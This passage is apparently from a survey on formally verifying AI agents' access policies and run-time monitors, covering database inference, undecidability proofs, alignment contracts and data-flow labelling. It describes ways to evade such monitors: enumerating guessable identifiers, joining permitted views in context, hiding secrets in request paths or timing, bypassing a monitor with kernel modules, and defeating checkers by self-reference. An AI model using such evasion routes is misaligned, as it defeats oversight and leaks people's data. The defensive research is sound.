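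Agent frameworks can instead cap the number of agents and files that exist at once. Limiting the depth of delegation is not enough, since one parent can start any number of children. With three levels of delegation and at most ten live children per agent, at most 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents can exist at a time. If the number of files and other stored values is also capped, the system is state-bounded, however many agents come and go during a run. But the monitor then has to refuse an eleventh live child even when the task needs one, and the search may still be far too large to finish.

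## What an agent can deduce by combining permitted queries

An agent that can only read from a database may still reach data that its policy should protect. It can use the result of one lookup as the input to another. For example, a directory may supply the employee number that a salary tool requires. The agent can also deduce the answer to a forbidden query from the answers to permitted ones. A program can find every possible chain of lookups, but this takes much more computation once rules restrict their order and inputs. No algorithm can decide in general whether the permitted answers determine a forbidden one, even for queries without recursion or negation.

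### Lookups that supply each other's inputs

Suppose the office agent has three tools for the personnel database:

- find_person(name) returns a person's employee number.
- list_reports(number) returns the names of the people who report to that employee.
- get_salary(number) returns that employee's salary.

If a user's request mentions Alice, the agent can look up her employee number, then her salary and the names of her direct reports, and continue down the hierarchy. An administrator may overlook this and consider get_salary harmless because the agent starts without any employee numbers.

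Database theorists call such a restriction an access pattern: a table is readable only to someone who supplies values for certain columns. Benedikt, Bourhis and Ley (2012), in *Querying Schemas With Access Restrictions*, call a sequence of lookups grounded if every input either was known at the start or occurred in an earlier result. A recursive Datalog program computes everything that grounded lookups can obtain:

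```
Name("Alice").
Number(e) :- Name(n), Person(n, e).
Name(m)   :- Number(e), Reports(e, m).
Pay(e, s) :- Number(e), Salary(e, s).
```

Person, Reports and Salary are the tables behind the tools, and Name and Number collect the values the agent has found. Suppose Alice (number 17) manages Bob (23), Bob manages Carol (31), and Dan (40) runs another department. The program derives Number(17), then Alice's salary and the name Bob, and continues until it has the salaries of Alice, Bob and Carol. It never derives Dan's salary, because no result contains his name or number. One can construct such a program for every conjunctive query in linear time, and like all Datalog programs, it always halts.

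Groundedness is a risky assumption for agents, because they can guess inputs. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a paper on language-model interfaces to databases, lists brute-force enumeration among the attacks it considers. In its example, the attacker asks for the disability status of student 3, then student 4, then student 20. Employee numbers are just as easy to guess, and a correct guess would give the agent Dan's salary. A sound analysis has to treat every guessable input as known, which here means deleting the condition Number(e) from the last rule. The condition can stay if the identifiers are long and random.

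The database may change after the check, so an administrator may want to know whether any possible database would let the agent obtain a salary. If the policy permits or forbids whole tools and the data can be arbitrary, a program only has to track types of values. It marks a type as obtainable when a permitted tool returns it and all the tool's inputs are obtainable. In this example, the agent can use a name to get a number, then use the number to get a salary. If the administrator forbids find_person, the agent can't take the first step, so it can't obtain a salary unless it can guess a number.

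### AccLTL: rules about the order and inputs of lookups

A company may want to permit get_salary only for numbers that find_person has returned, or only after some other lookup. Benedikt and colleagues designed a logic, AccLTL, for such rules. Its formulas describe a sequence of lookups with the operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Inside these operators are database queries about the current lookup's inputs and about the facts revealed before and after it. The rule about get_salary becomes

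always (another tool runs, or get_salary runs with some e for which an earlier lookup revealed Person(n, e)).

To verify a policy, one writes a formula that combines the policy's restrictions with a violation of the requirement, then checks whether any sequence of lookups and results satisfies it. If none does, the violation can't happen on any database.

| What the formulas can express | Deciding whether any sequence satisfies them |
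|---|---|
| Any true-or-false combination of positive queries about data and inputs | undecidable |
| The same, with no negated conditions on inputs (AccLTL⁺) | in 3EXPTIME, and 2EXPTIME-hard |
| AccLTL⁺ with ≠ | undecidable |
| Which tool runs, but not its inputs | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with "next" as the only temporal operator | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if swapping its yes and no answers gives a problem in Π₂ᵖ. For AccLTL⁺, Benedikt and colleagues translate each formula into an automaton that reads sequences of lookups. Checking whether such an automaton accepts any sequence is 2EXPTIME-complete, but the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula.

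The full logic is undecidable because it can require an input to be absent from a table, as in "look up only numbers that no earlier result contained". AccLTL⁺ excludes such conditions but can still express groundedness, the rule about get_salary, and rules about the order of lookups. Its decision procedure reduces the question to whether a non-recursive query contains a recursive Datalog program, which is a decidable case of query containment.

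Formulas that mention tools but not inputs can require that find_person be called before get_salary, but not that both calls concern the same employee. They are easier to check because a satisfiable formula always has a satisfying sequence that reveals only polynomially many facts. Given any satisfying sequence, one can keep only the facts that make the formula's positive queries true. A standard procedure for temporal logic can then search the remaining possibilities.

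Integrity rules such as "each grade has only one salary" need the symbol ≠. Adding ≠ doesn't make satisfiability harder to decide when formulas can't mention inputs, but it makes AccLTL⁺ undecidable, so no program can handle every combination of rules about where inputs come from and rules about which values determine others. Satisfiability is also undecidable for formulas that can describe what alternative lookups might reveal, even just one step ahead.

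### When permitted answers fix a forbidden one

Suppose the personnel database has a table Staff(employee, grade, salary). The policy permits a view of employees with their grades and a view of grades with their salaries, but forbids the query that lists employees with their salaries. If each grade has one salary, the agent can match the two views on grade and recover every employee's salary.

Without that rule, the views may leave the answer open. Consider two databases:

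| Employee | Grade | Salary in database 1 | Salary in database 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Bob | 5 | 4,500 | 4,000 |

In both databases, one view shows Alice and Bob in grade 5, and the other shows that grade 5 has salaries of 4,000 and 4,500. The agent can't tell which database it is querying, so it can't tell which person earns which salary.

A set of views **V** determines a query Q if, for all databases I and I',

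**V**(I) = **V**(I') implies Q(I) = Q(I').

The two databases above prove that the views do not determine the salary query. If each grade must have one salary, however, the views do determine it. The two databases are then no longer a counterexample, because both violate that constraint.

Deciding determinacy is much harder than deciding containment, which is NP-complete for conjunctive queries. Tomasz Gogacz and Jerzy Marcinkowski proved that determinacy is undecidable for conjunctive views and queries, first when databases may be infinite (*The Hunt for a Red Spider*, 2015) and then for finite databases (*Red Spider Meets a Rainworm*, 2016).

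The difficulty arises because the natural way to prove determinacy may never finish. The proof starts with an answer to Q in database I and the facts that produce it. These facts put rows into the views, so I' must contain facts that produce the same rows, perhaps with new unknown values. Those facts may produce further view rows, which database I must match in turn, and so on. The proof is complete if the facts forced into I' ever produce the same answer to Q.

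To protect the salary query, a verifier must prove that the allowed views do not determine the query's answer. A pair of databases that agree on the views but disagree on the query proves this. The verifier can go through all finite pairs in order of size, pass the policy on this test if it finds such a pair, and reject the policy if time runs out. A monitor could instead use determinacy to permit a query whose answer the allowed views already reveal. Blockaid, an access-control system for web applications, checks a generalised form of determinacy. A monitor that uses determinacy this way can safely refuse a query if it finds no proof of determinacy.

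### Cases where determinacy is decidable

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy*, give a test for whether a set of views determines a query's answer. Each view must select rows and columns from a single table, and the query may join several tables but use each only once. Roughly, every row that contributes to the answer must appear in some view that shows enough of it, meaning that replacing the row with any other that looks the same in that view leaves the answer unchanged.

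In the salary example without the grade rule, the row (Alice, 5, 4000) looks the same as (Alice, 5, 4500) in the view of employees and grades, though the salaries differ. It looks the same as (Bob, 5, 4000) in the view of grades and salaries, though the employees differ. Neither view shows both the employee and the salary, so the test correctly finds that the views do not determine the query. An SMT solver can carry out the test if it can decide the conditions that select the rows. The theorem does not account for integrity rules, so it does not cover the case in which each grade has one salary. Zhang and colleagues also call the result "still quite limited", because real views often contain joins.

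Other results mark out more of the boundary:

- Determinacy is decidable for conjunctive queries when every view returns a single column, or when there is only one view and it follows a path of fixed length.
- It is undecidable for path queries that use regular expressions, as Głuch, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja (2018), in *Can One Escape Red Chains?*, proved.
- SQL normally keeps duplicate rows, which changes the problem. Kwiecień, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja (2021), in *Determinacy of Real Conjunctive Queries. The Boolean Case*, proved that determinacy is then decidable for yes-or-no conjunctive queries but undecidable for unions of them.

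Even a correct finding of "not determined" is a weak guarantee, since it means only that the views don't reveal the secret in at least one possible database. If Alice is the only employee in grade 9, the two views reveal her salary whether or not the grade rule holds. Chirkova and Yu (2013), in *Detecting Information Leakage in Database Access Control With Help from Data Exchange*, therefore start from the actual contents of the views and ask which answers to the secret query must be true. *Exact Detection of Information Leakage* develops a more precise method for answering the same question. Such a check would find the leak in grade 9, but a monitor would have to repeat it whenever the data changed. The check would also miss partial leaks, such as in grade 5, where the agent can narrow Alice's salary to two figures.

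### Perfect secrecy

Miklau and Suciu (2006), in *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange*, define a test that catches partial leaks too. They treat every possible row as present or absent with some probability, independently of the others. A secret query S is secure with respect to the views **V** if seeing the views never changes the probability of any answer:

P[S = s] = P[S = s | **V** = v] for all possible answers s and v.

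Suppose a table pairs the employees Alice and Bob with grades 5 and 6, and each of the four possible rows is independently present with probability 1/2. The view lists the employees, and the secret query lists the grades. Of the 16 equally likely databases, three have 5 as their only grade. If the view shows only Bob, three databases remain, and one of them has 5 as its only grade. Seeing the view raises the probability that 5 is the only grade from 3/16 to 1/3, so the query is not secure, even though the view contains no grades.

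A logical test can replace the probabilities. A row is critical for a query if deleting it from some database changes the query's answer. Miklau and Suciu prove that S is secure under every probability distribution exactly when no row is critical for both S and a view. In the example, all four rows are critical for both queries.

If this test shows that S is secure with respect to each view separately, then S is secure with respect to all of them together, so a verifier doesn't have to check combinations of views. Sub-agents that pool their results also learn nothing about S.

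However, the test rejects almost any view that reads the same rows as the secret query. A list of employees' names fails when salaries are secret, because it indicates how many rows the table has. A list of managers' names passes when the secret is the names in human resources, because the two queries depend on different rows. Totals fail whenever they include a row that the secret depends on. That is reasonable when the agent can find Alice's salary by subtracting her team's payroll without her from the team's full payroll, but the test also rejects a company-wide total that reveals almost nothing about her. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) argues that perfect secrecy suits data publishing better than access control, because a leak in one hypothetical database is enough to block a view.

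The basic test can also be too lenient, because it assumes rows are independent. Suppose the view shows managers' grades and salaries, and the secret is the grades and salaries in human resources. No row is critical for both, so the secret passes the test. But if everyone in the company at the same grade earns the same salary, a grade 5 manager's salary reveals what everyone else in grade 5 earns. Miklau and Suciu extended their definition to cover prior knowledge of such rules, but left arbitrary dependencies between rows as an open problem.

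The complexity of the test is less certain than the original paper suggests. Miklau and Suciu stated that it is Π₂ᵖ-complete for conjunctive queries, and *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* repeats this. But Kostylev and Suciu (2018), in *A Note on the Hardness of the Critical Tuple Problem*, found an error in the hardness proof, which treats a mapping as a homomorphism when it is not always one. They could prove only that deciding whether a row is not critical is NP-hard and belongs to Π₂ᵖ, and they left the exact complexity open. The same two bounds apply to the secrecy test.

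A quicker check compares every condition of the secret query with every condition of the views. If no single row could match both conditions of any pair, the query is secure. The check is sound but incomplete, because a row can match a condition without being critical. Miklau and Suciu illustrate this with the query

Q :- R(x, y, z, z, u), R(x, x, x, y, y).

The row R(a, a, b, b, c) matches the first condition. This match sets both x and y to a, so only the row R(a, a, a, a, a) can match the second condition. That row also matches the first condition, so deleting R(a, a, b, b, c) never changes the answer. Miklau and Suciu expect such false alarms to be rare.

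### Refusing or altering answers at run time

Controlled query evaluation uses a component called a censor to withhold enough answers that the rest cannot be combined to reveal a secret. In *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015), a censor returns some or all of the true answers to each query. It preserves confidentiality if all the answers it would ever give, together with the rules that users know, never imply a secret. With such a censor, an agent cannot deduce a secret by asking more questions. A censor is optimal if no other censor that preserves confidentiality reveals more.

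Suppose a database records that Alice is in grade 5 and that grade 5 earns 4,000, but Alice's salary is secret. One optimal censor hides her grade, and another hides the salary for that grade. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) explains that a system needs a strategy for answering when several censors are possible. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) avoids an arbitrary choice by returning only the answers that all optimal censors would give, so in this example the system confirms neither fact.

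That paper also tests whether the answers could have come from a database without secrets. This is always possible for yes-or-no conjunctive queries, but not always for unions of them, which join queries with "or". In Alice's case, the system has refused to confirm separately that Alice is in grade 5 or that grade 5 earns 4,000. The agent then asks whether either fact is true. Each optimal censor reveals one of the two facts, so all of them answer yes. If only one fact were true, there would be no secret to protect and the system would have confirmed it. The agent can therefore conclude that both are true and that Alice earns 4,000.

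*CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability (extended version)* (2020) builds this requirement into the censor. For every database, the censor gives the same answers that it would give on some database without secrets, so the user can't tell which of the two is real. *Achieving Data Privacy through Secrecy Views and Null-Based Virtual Updates* (2011) instead leaves the stored data unchanged but answers queries as if certain values were null (missing), so that the secret view reveals no real values. This could confuse an agent, which may report that Alice has no grade when the system has only hidden it.

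### Which results have reached agents

Published work on AI agents does not seem to have used access patterns, determinacy or controlled query evaluation. The results on access patterns apply to agents if a tool's signature is treated as an access pattern, with required arguments as input columns and returned fields as the other columns. This works for query_hr, which looks up one record by its key. It works less well for read_file, because a file may contain employee numbers, names or anything else, so a sound analysis has to assume that the tool can return every type of value. Determinacy, perfect secrecy and controlled query evaluation depend on the exact query behind each tool, not just its signature.

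Research on agents has mostly measured these leaks or tried to reduce them with language models. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) distinguishes between deductions that need only one response and disclosures that need several, and finds that controls on individual steps address the second kind least. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) presents TOP-Bench, which gives an agent a harmless request and six candidate tools. Several tool results together support a sensitive conclusion that no single result supports. TOP-Bench uses a judge and an audit to decide what the results support, whereas establishing determinacy requires a proof that covers all databases.

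*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) spreads a private fact across several agents and tests two defences. In the first, each agent reasons about what a questioner may be trying to infer. In the second, the agents decide together whether to answer. The first defence reduced leakage but blocked more legitimate work than the second. Neither guarantees that the answers agents still give are safe.

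Controls on model-written database queries have a narrower purpose. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) restricts the words a model can choose as it writes a query, so that the query obeys limits on column access. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes policies about which input rows contribute to which output rows. Either approach could stop a query that joins employees to salaries, but an agent can request grades and salary scales in separate queries and match them in its context, so that no query performs the join.

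A policy can prevent this by permitting either view but not both. *Disjunctive Policies for Database-Backed Programs* (Ahmadian, Soloviev and Balliu, 2023) uses determinacy to enforce such either-or rules on ordinary programs before they run. An agent's monitor could enforce the salary rule with two Booleans that record which views the agent has read, and searching their four possible states would verify it. The record would also have to cover later sessions and any sub-agents, because the agent could save a grade to a file today and combine it with the salary scale tomorrow.

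## Tools that run arbitrary code: undecidability and cautious approximation

A lookup in a personnel database has a fixed definition, so a verifier can determine what each call may return. Many agents also have a tool that runs programs the model writes during the session. A policy can permit or forbid calls to this tool, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will do something forbidden. Verifiers have to restrict the programs, overestimate their effects, limit how long they run, or check each effect as it occurs.

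### From the halting problem to a forbidden email

Suppose the office agent gets a tool run_script(code), and scripts can send email. For any Turing machine M and input x, someone can write this script:

```
simulate M on input x
send_email("eve@example.net", "salaries.csv")
```

The simulation runs in memory and has no outside effects, so the script attempts a forbidden email only if it reaches its last line, which happens exactly when M halts on x. A program that could determine for every script whether it ever attempts a forbidden email could therefore solve the halting problem by examining this script. The halting problem is undecidable, so no such program exists.

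David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, state a general version. Call a tool clean under a contract C if no input makes it attempt an effect that C forbids. Let U be an undecidable property, and let encode be a function that turns each instance x into a tool such that

U(x) holds exactly when encode(x) is clean.

Then it is undecidable whether a tool is clean. If U is "M does not halt on x", the script above is encode(x). This construction works whenever the tool language can simulate a Turing machine and a tool can attempt at least one forbidden effect.

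The Lean version of the theorem assumes a suitable encoding, so Lean has checked only that such an encoding implies undecidability. The paper argues in prose that one exists. The printed theorem also omits the necessary condition that encode is computable. Without it, encode could map every x with property U to a harmless tool and every other x to a harmful one, and the theorem would wrongly imply undecidability even for a language with only two tools. The conclusion still holds because a program can write the script above.

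Rice's theorem extends the result to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. All such properties are undecidable, including "never emails salaries.csv to an outsider" and "always returns an answer". The proof uses the same trick of simulating M first and then behaving like a program whose classification would reveal that M halted. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, so a checker can easily search a script for the word send_email, but a script can assemble that word from pieces when it runs.

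Running a script can reveal a violation but cannot prove that none will occur. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. The program passed every test, in runs of up to a million steps.

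Some leaks cannot be confirmed by watching a program run. Suppose a program should publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. If its report for one memo has ten lines so far and its report for the other has eleven, an observer cannot tell whether the first run has finished or is just slow.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the halting problem to an agent that runs a program p and then, if p returns, runs a dangerous program q. No algorithm can predict for every input whether this agent will run q, even though the agent's own logic is trivial. A policy verifier does not need this prediction, because it treats every permitted call as possible at any time. If the policy permits q, the verifier rejects the policy whether or not p returns. Recognising q is still difficult, because an agent can write infinitely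 many programs that behave exactly like q, and by Rice's theorem no filter can identify them all without also blocking programs that behave differently.

### Does undecidability rule out assessing risk in advance?

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion in *SoK*, a survey of agent authorization: "this undecidability renders risk pre-quantification impossible". Their proof describes an agent instructed to simulate a program M on an input and to execute DELETE_ROOT only if M halts. A verifier that classified every such agent correctly would solve the halting problem.

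That argument applies to an idealised agent that has unlimited memory and never makes a mistake in the simulation, and it shows only that no single procedure gives the right answer for all agents. A particular agent may still have a short safety proof. For example, a script that adds up a column of numbers and then stops will not send any email. The survey's own agent becomes harmless if the monitor forbids DELETE_ROOT, whether or not M halts.

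The survey also moves from a yes-or-no question to a quantity. Assessing a risk often means finding an upper limit on the damage. If an agent may issue at most three refunds of at most $500 each, it can lose no more than $1,500 through refunds, whatever the model does. The survey's proposed remedy compares trust in the agent with a number for the action's potential destructiveness, which someone has to estimate before the action runs.

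The survey is right that permissions often don't distinguish between the purposes an action can serve. An agent allowed to read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. But this problem comes from limits on what the policy can express, and it would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them. That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may be writing the agent's scripts and could construct such cases. Franco and Gershenson show that an agent can defeat any checker that always answers by running the checker on the agent's own description and then doing the opposite of what the checker predicts.

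### What each way out gives up

A company can restrict the language by replacing run_script with a tool that accepts only a fixed list of spreadsheet operations. A verifier can then work out every possible effect, but the agent can no longer do jobs that need other operations. Not every restriction makes verification decidable. For example, banning deletion from access-matrix commands left the safety question undecidable.

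A less severe restriction accepts any program that comes with a proof of its safety. Checking a proof is easy, but someone has to find it, and some safe programs will always lack one. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound set of rules n bits long omits a safe program of about n bits. He therefore suggests the more modest goal of a checkable list that contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program.

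**Over-approximating effects.** An analyser can compute a set of effects that includes everything a program might do. When the program has two branches, the analyser adds the effects of both, even if one of them can never run. If the set contains nothing forbidden, the program is safe. For the script that simulates M, the set includes the email, so the analyser rejects the script even when M runs forever and the script never sends the email. This method rejects some harmless programs to avoid accepting a harmful one.

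If the system stops every script after T steps, each script's behaviour is decidable, because a script can read at most T symbols of input in that time, which leaves finitely many cases to examine. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right must use essentially all T steps on some programs, so checking them takes about as long as running them. For agents with bounded context, values and running time, Franco and Gershenson find that the problem is PSPACE-complete. The limit also makes longer jobs fail. If it applies only to the analysis and not to the scripts themselves, the analysis misses any violation that first occurs after step T.

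A run-time monitor can wait until the script tries to send an email, then allow or block it. The monitor never has to predict what the script will do, but the script may already have changed files by the time it is blocked. Tether avoids leaving work half-finished by holding back a command's effects until it has checked them, though it blocked 2% to 5% of harmless runs in its tests.

### A safety proof does not show that work gets done

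An over-approximation includes every real sequence of events, so it can prove that a bad state is unreachable, but not that a useful task will succeed. Suppose the office agent must convert a report to PDF before sending it, and an analyser has established that the conversion tool writes no file except report.pdf. In the model, the agent can convert the report and send it. But a broken tool that writes nothing, or one that never returns, also stays within this limit, and no upper limit on effects can distinguish these tools from a working one.

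To prove that the task can succeed, a verifier needs a set of effects that the tool is certain to have, whereas a safety proof uses the set of effects it may have. The certain effects are hard to find when a tool runs arbitrary code, since even whether a script eventually stops is undecidable. Test runs help more with proving completion than with proving safety, because one successful run proves that success is possible, at least for that input.

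### Alignment contracts

David and colleagues use contracts to apply the run-time approach to agents that look for security holes. In their example, a client lets an agent test all subdomains of example.com. The agent may send at most 10,000 requests, all of them GET or HEAD, which fetch a page or its headers. It may not use local files or start programs, and it may send its reports only to the operator's dashboard.

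The monitor keeps a record of the effects it has let through. It admits another one only if five conditions hold:

1. The target is within the contract's scope.
2. The contract allows this type of effect.
3. The contract does not forbid it.
4. For each limited resource, the cost of this effect plus all earlier costs stays within the budget.
5. Every data flow declared for the effect goes to a permitted destination.

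Suppose a page on api.example.com redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor allows the request for the page but blocks the redirected request because the new address is out of scope. It also blocks a POST request to the client's login page because the contract does not permit that method.

The soundness theorem states that, for every finite sequence of proposed effects, the effects the monitor lets through satisfy the contract. Lean has verified the proof, which is a short induction. An empty record satisfies the contract, blocking an effect leaves the record unchanged, and the monitor adds an effect only after checking all five conditions. The theorem assumes nothing about what proposes the effects, so it covers both a hijacked model and an undecidable script.

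A contract C' refines C if it has the same or a narrower scope, allows no additional effects or disclosures, forbids at least as much, and has no higher budgets. It must also track every resource that C tracks, and measure resource use and data flows in the same way. Every sequence that satisfies C' then also satisfies C. Widening a grant cannot block a later call, as it could with Agenra's quotas, because each resource has a single running total and the monitor never has to match a call to the grant it counts against.

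The refinement rule is sound but incomplete. If an administrator adds POST to both the allowed and the forbidden effects, the new contract permits nothing more than the old one but still fails the rule because its list of allowed effects has grown. Comparing the scopes and effect lists is again a subsumption problem, so its difficulty depends on the conditions used in those scopes and lists.

Each check takes time proportional to the number of tracked resources plus the number of declared data flows, provided the monitor stores running totals. The example contract tracks one resource. This estimate excludes the time needed to turn network traffic into events and resolve domain names to addresses.

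The guarantee depends on what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption. Every real effect must produce a correct event, the event must reach the monitor before the effect occurs, and nothing may carry out the effect after a denial. The software that creates the events must also declare every data flow the contract is supposed to control. A hook in the operating-system kernel cannot distinguish GET from POST inside an encrypted connection, so this contract needs a proxy or a wrapper around the tool. A downloaded tool that bypasses the monitor, for example by loading a kernel module, voids the guarantee.

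Even a perfect monitor of this type misses some data leaks. Its record of a web request includes the destination, method and size, but not the path or the body. If a malicious server is within the contract's scope, the agent could put a stolen password in the path of a GET request to that server, and the monitor would let it through unless the tool had declared the disclosure. The agent could also encode information in the delays between requests, which the contract does not restrict. Because the monitor has no information about motives, it treats an honest and a malicious model the same way if they produce the same events. The paper develops the formal model without evaluating a working monitor, so it provides no evidence about how much useful testing such a contract would prevent.

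### Data flow through a language model

Declaring a data flow requires knowing what the data depends on. Ordinary analysers trace these dependencies through program code, but a call to a language model has no readable code connecting its inputs to its output. The cautious solution is to assume that every input may affect every output.

*SPA* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan before running it, follows this rule. A model's output gets the combined labels of all its inputs, plus the label of whatever determined that the call would happen. This second label covers implicit flows, which Tether's copy rule can miss. The rule is sound but coarse, and labels spread until little remains usable. For instance, the agent in the FORGE tests completed less than half as many tasks under a policy based on such labels.

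Several systems therefore try to estimate which inputs influenced an output. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes an approach that derives less restrictive labels from those inputs. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) passes a label through the model if the labelled data causally contributed to the output, even if the data only affected a decision. Each label has a confidence score between 0 and 1. A monitor that ignores labels with low scores can miss a real flow, so its soundness depends on the quality of the estimates.

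*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies these flows with 25 labels. Its system, PRISM, compares the data that a program inserts into each slot of a prompt with the model's output. The labels describe how much of the data is preserved, from exact copying through paraphrase and summary to a single yes or no, and whether the output is prose, structured data or executable code. Four of the labels mean that none of the data reaches the output, because the model ignored it, lacked context, lacked a capability, or refused on policy grounds. PRISM treats a slot as blocked only if all its labels are among these four, which was the case for 7% of 8,119 examples from real applications.

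The team then tested whether attacker-controlled data could pass through a model call to a dangerous operation, such as running a command. Human reviewers had found that it could in 110 of 353 cases. In the table, precision is the share of reported flows that were real, recall is the share of real flows that a method reported, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
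| Assume that everything flows through | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Best language model without the taxonomy | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM, with GPT-5.5 analysing the surrounding code | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM reduced the false alarms from 243 to about 39, but it missed 7 of the 110 real flows, so it is not sound. Most misses came from the language model that traced data through the surrounding code, and the rest came from wrong labels. Xu and colleagues claim soundness only for the step through the model call, and only if the labels are right. If they are, PRISM never treats data that influenced the model's output as blocked, but it can still miss where that output goes in the surrounding code.

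Correct labels are hard to guarantee against an attacker. PRISM assigns labels by observing what the model does with plausible data, but a model that ignores an ordinary document may follow hidden instructions in another. PRISM also counts a refusal as blocked, even though a refusal can reveal something about a file, such as when the model refuses to summarise it because it contains medical records. PRISM therefore seems better suited to finding vulnerabilities than to proving their absence.

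### ACaM: reading capabilities from a tool's code

A tool's description may not match its code. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that also reads a credentials file and sends its contents out with each request. The model receives only the description, so it cannot detect the leak.

ACaM analyzes tools' Python source to determine what they can do. In the paper's running example, one tool fetches news and stores its access token in a shared variable. Another tool reads the user's preferences from the same variable and sends them to a server, so it sends the token too. ACaM builds a graph of the tools and the places where they store data, marks the token as secret, and traces it from one tool to the other. A language model handles questions that depend on the code's purpose, such as whether sending a token to the news service is a leak or a normal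 login. Its answers cannot override what the static analysis has established.

ACaM keeps the cautious assumption for the agent's own model. Once untrusted or secret data enters the model's context, the analysis treats every tool the model can call as a possible recipient. It does not predict which tools the model will call or in what order.

On 24 agents that the researchers had annotated by hand, ACaM identified the tools' capabilities with an average F1 of 98.3%, compared with 93.4% for its static analysis alone and 81.4% for language models alone. It scored 0.980 out of 1 at reconstructing planted leaks that ran through several functions or tools, while language models alone scored at most 0.903. The team also ran it on 43 unmodified agents and built working attacks for ten of its findings. Two of these attacks ran malicious code while the agent was loading a file, before the model had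 made any decision.

ACaM is not sound either. If a script builds a file path while running, ACaM may be unable to determine which file it opens. ACaM then labels the contents as internal instead of secret, because labelling all such contents secret would cause too many false alarms. Santra and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide real leaks. The language model may also be wrong about whether a transfer is a leak. By default, the analysis skips components that pass data to each other in a cycle, although none of the 43 agents contained such a cycle. ACaM marks constructs it cannot resolve as "unknown". Treating every "unknown" as dangerous would make the analysis more cautious but would not correct a wrong label.

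### Checking that a skill stays within its declared capabilities

Agent skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, often from strangers. A skill can declare the capabilities it needs, such as reading certain files or contacting certain servers. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes three checks to prove that it uses no others:

- A static analyser over-approximates the effects of each script and compares them with the declaration. If a script runs text as code through eval or exec, the analyser assumes that it can have any effect, so the check fails.
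- The interface through which the model calls tools accepts only calls that use declared capabilities.
- A solver searches all sequences of up to about 100 calls for a change to the outside world without a matching approved entry in the log.

In Metere's worked example, a skill fetches web pages and summarises them. It declares that it contacts certain servers and reads from a cache folder. The analyser finds that the script also writes to that folder, so the skill's author has to declare the write or change the script.

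Metere argues that the three checks, combined with a check of the log during operation, guarantee capability containment in every session. But his definition of containment covers every capability in a session's record, including those in refused calls. A hijacked model can request an undeclared capability, which would violate the definition even if the interface refuses the call. The proof supports the weaker but still useful claim that no undeclared capability is ever exercised.

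The published code also does not meet the theorems' assumptions. The theorem requires a static analyser that misses no effect, but the code's analyser searches scripts for text patterns. It can miss a script that assembles the name of a file-deletion function at run time. For the third check, the code enumerates sequences of calls instead of using a solver. The example skill has three capabilities after the correction, and the model may also request something undeclared, so each call has four options. A session of 100 calls therefore has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences. An exhaustive search can cover only much shorter sessions.

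*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* claims that if the static analysis in its tool, SkillFortify, finds no violations, then no operation in the skill's code exceeds the skill's declared capabilities, as far as the analysis models the code. The paper leaves operations that a skill constructs at run time to a sandbox, which exists only as a design.

A reachability check is still needed alongside containment, because a skill that is allowed to read salaries.csv and contact any server can leak the file without exceeding its declared permissions.
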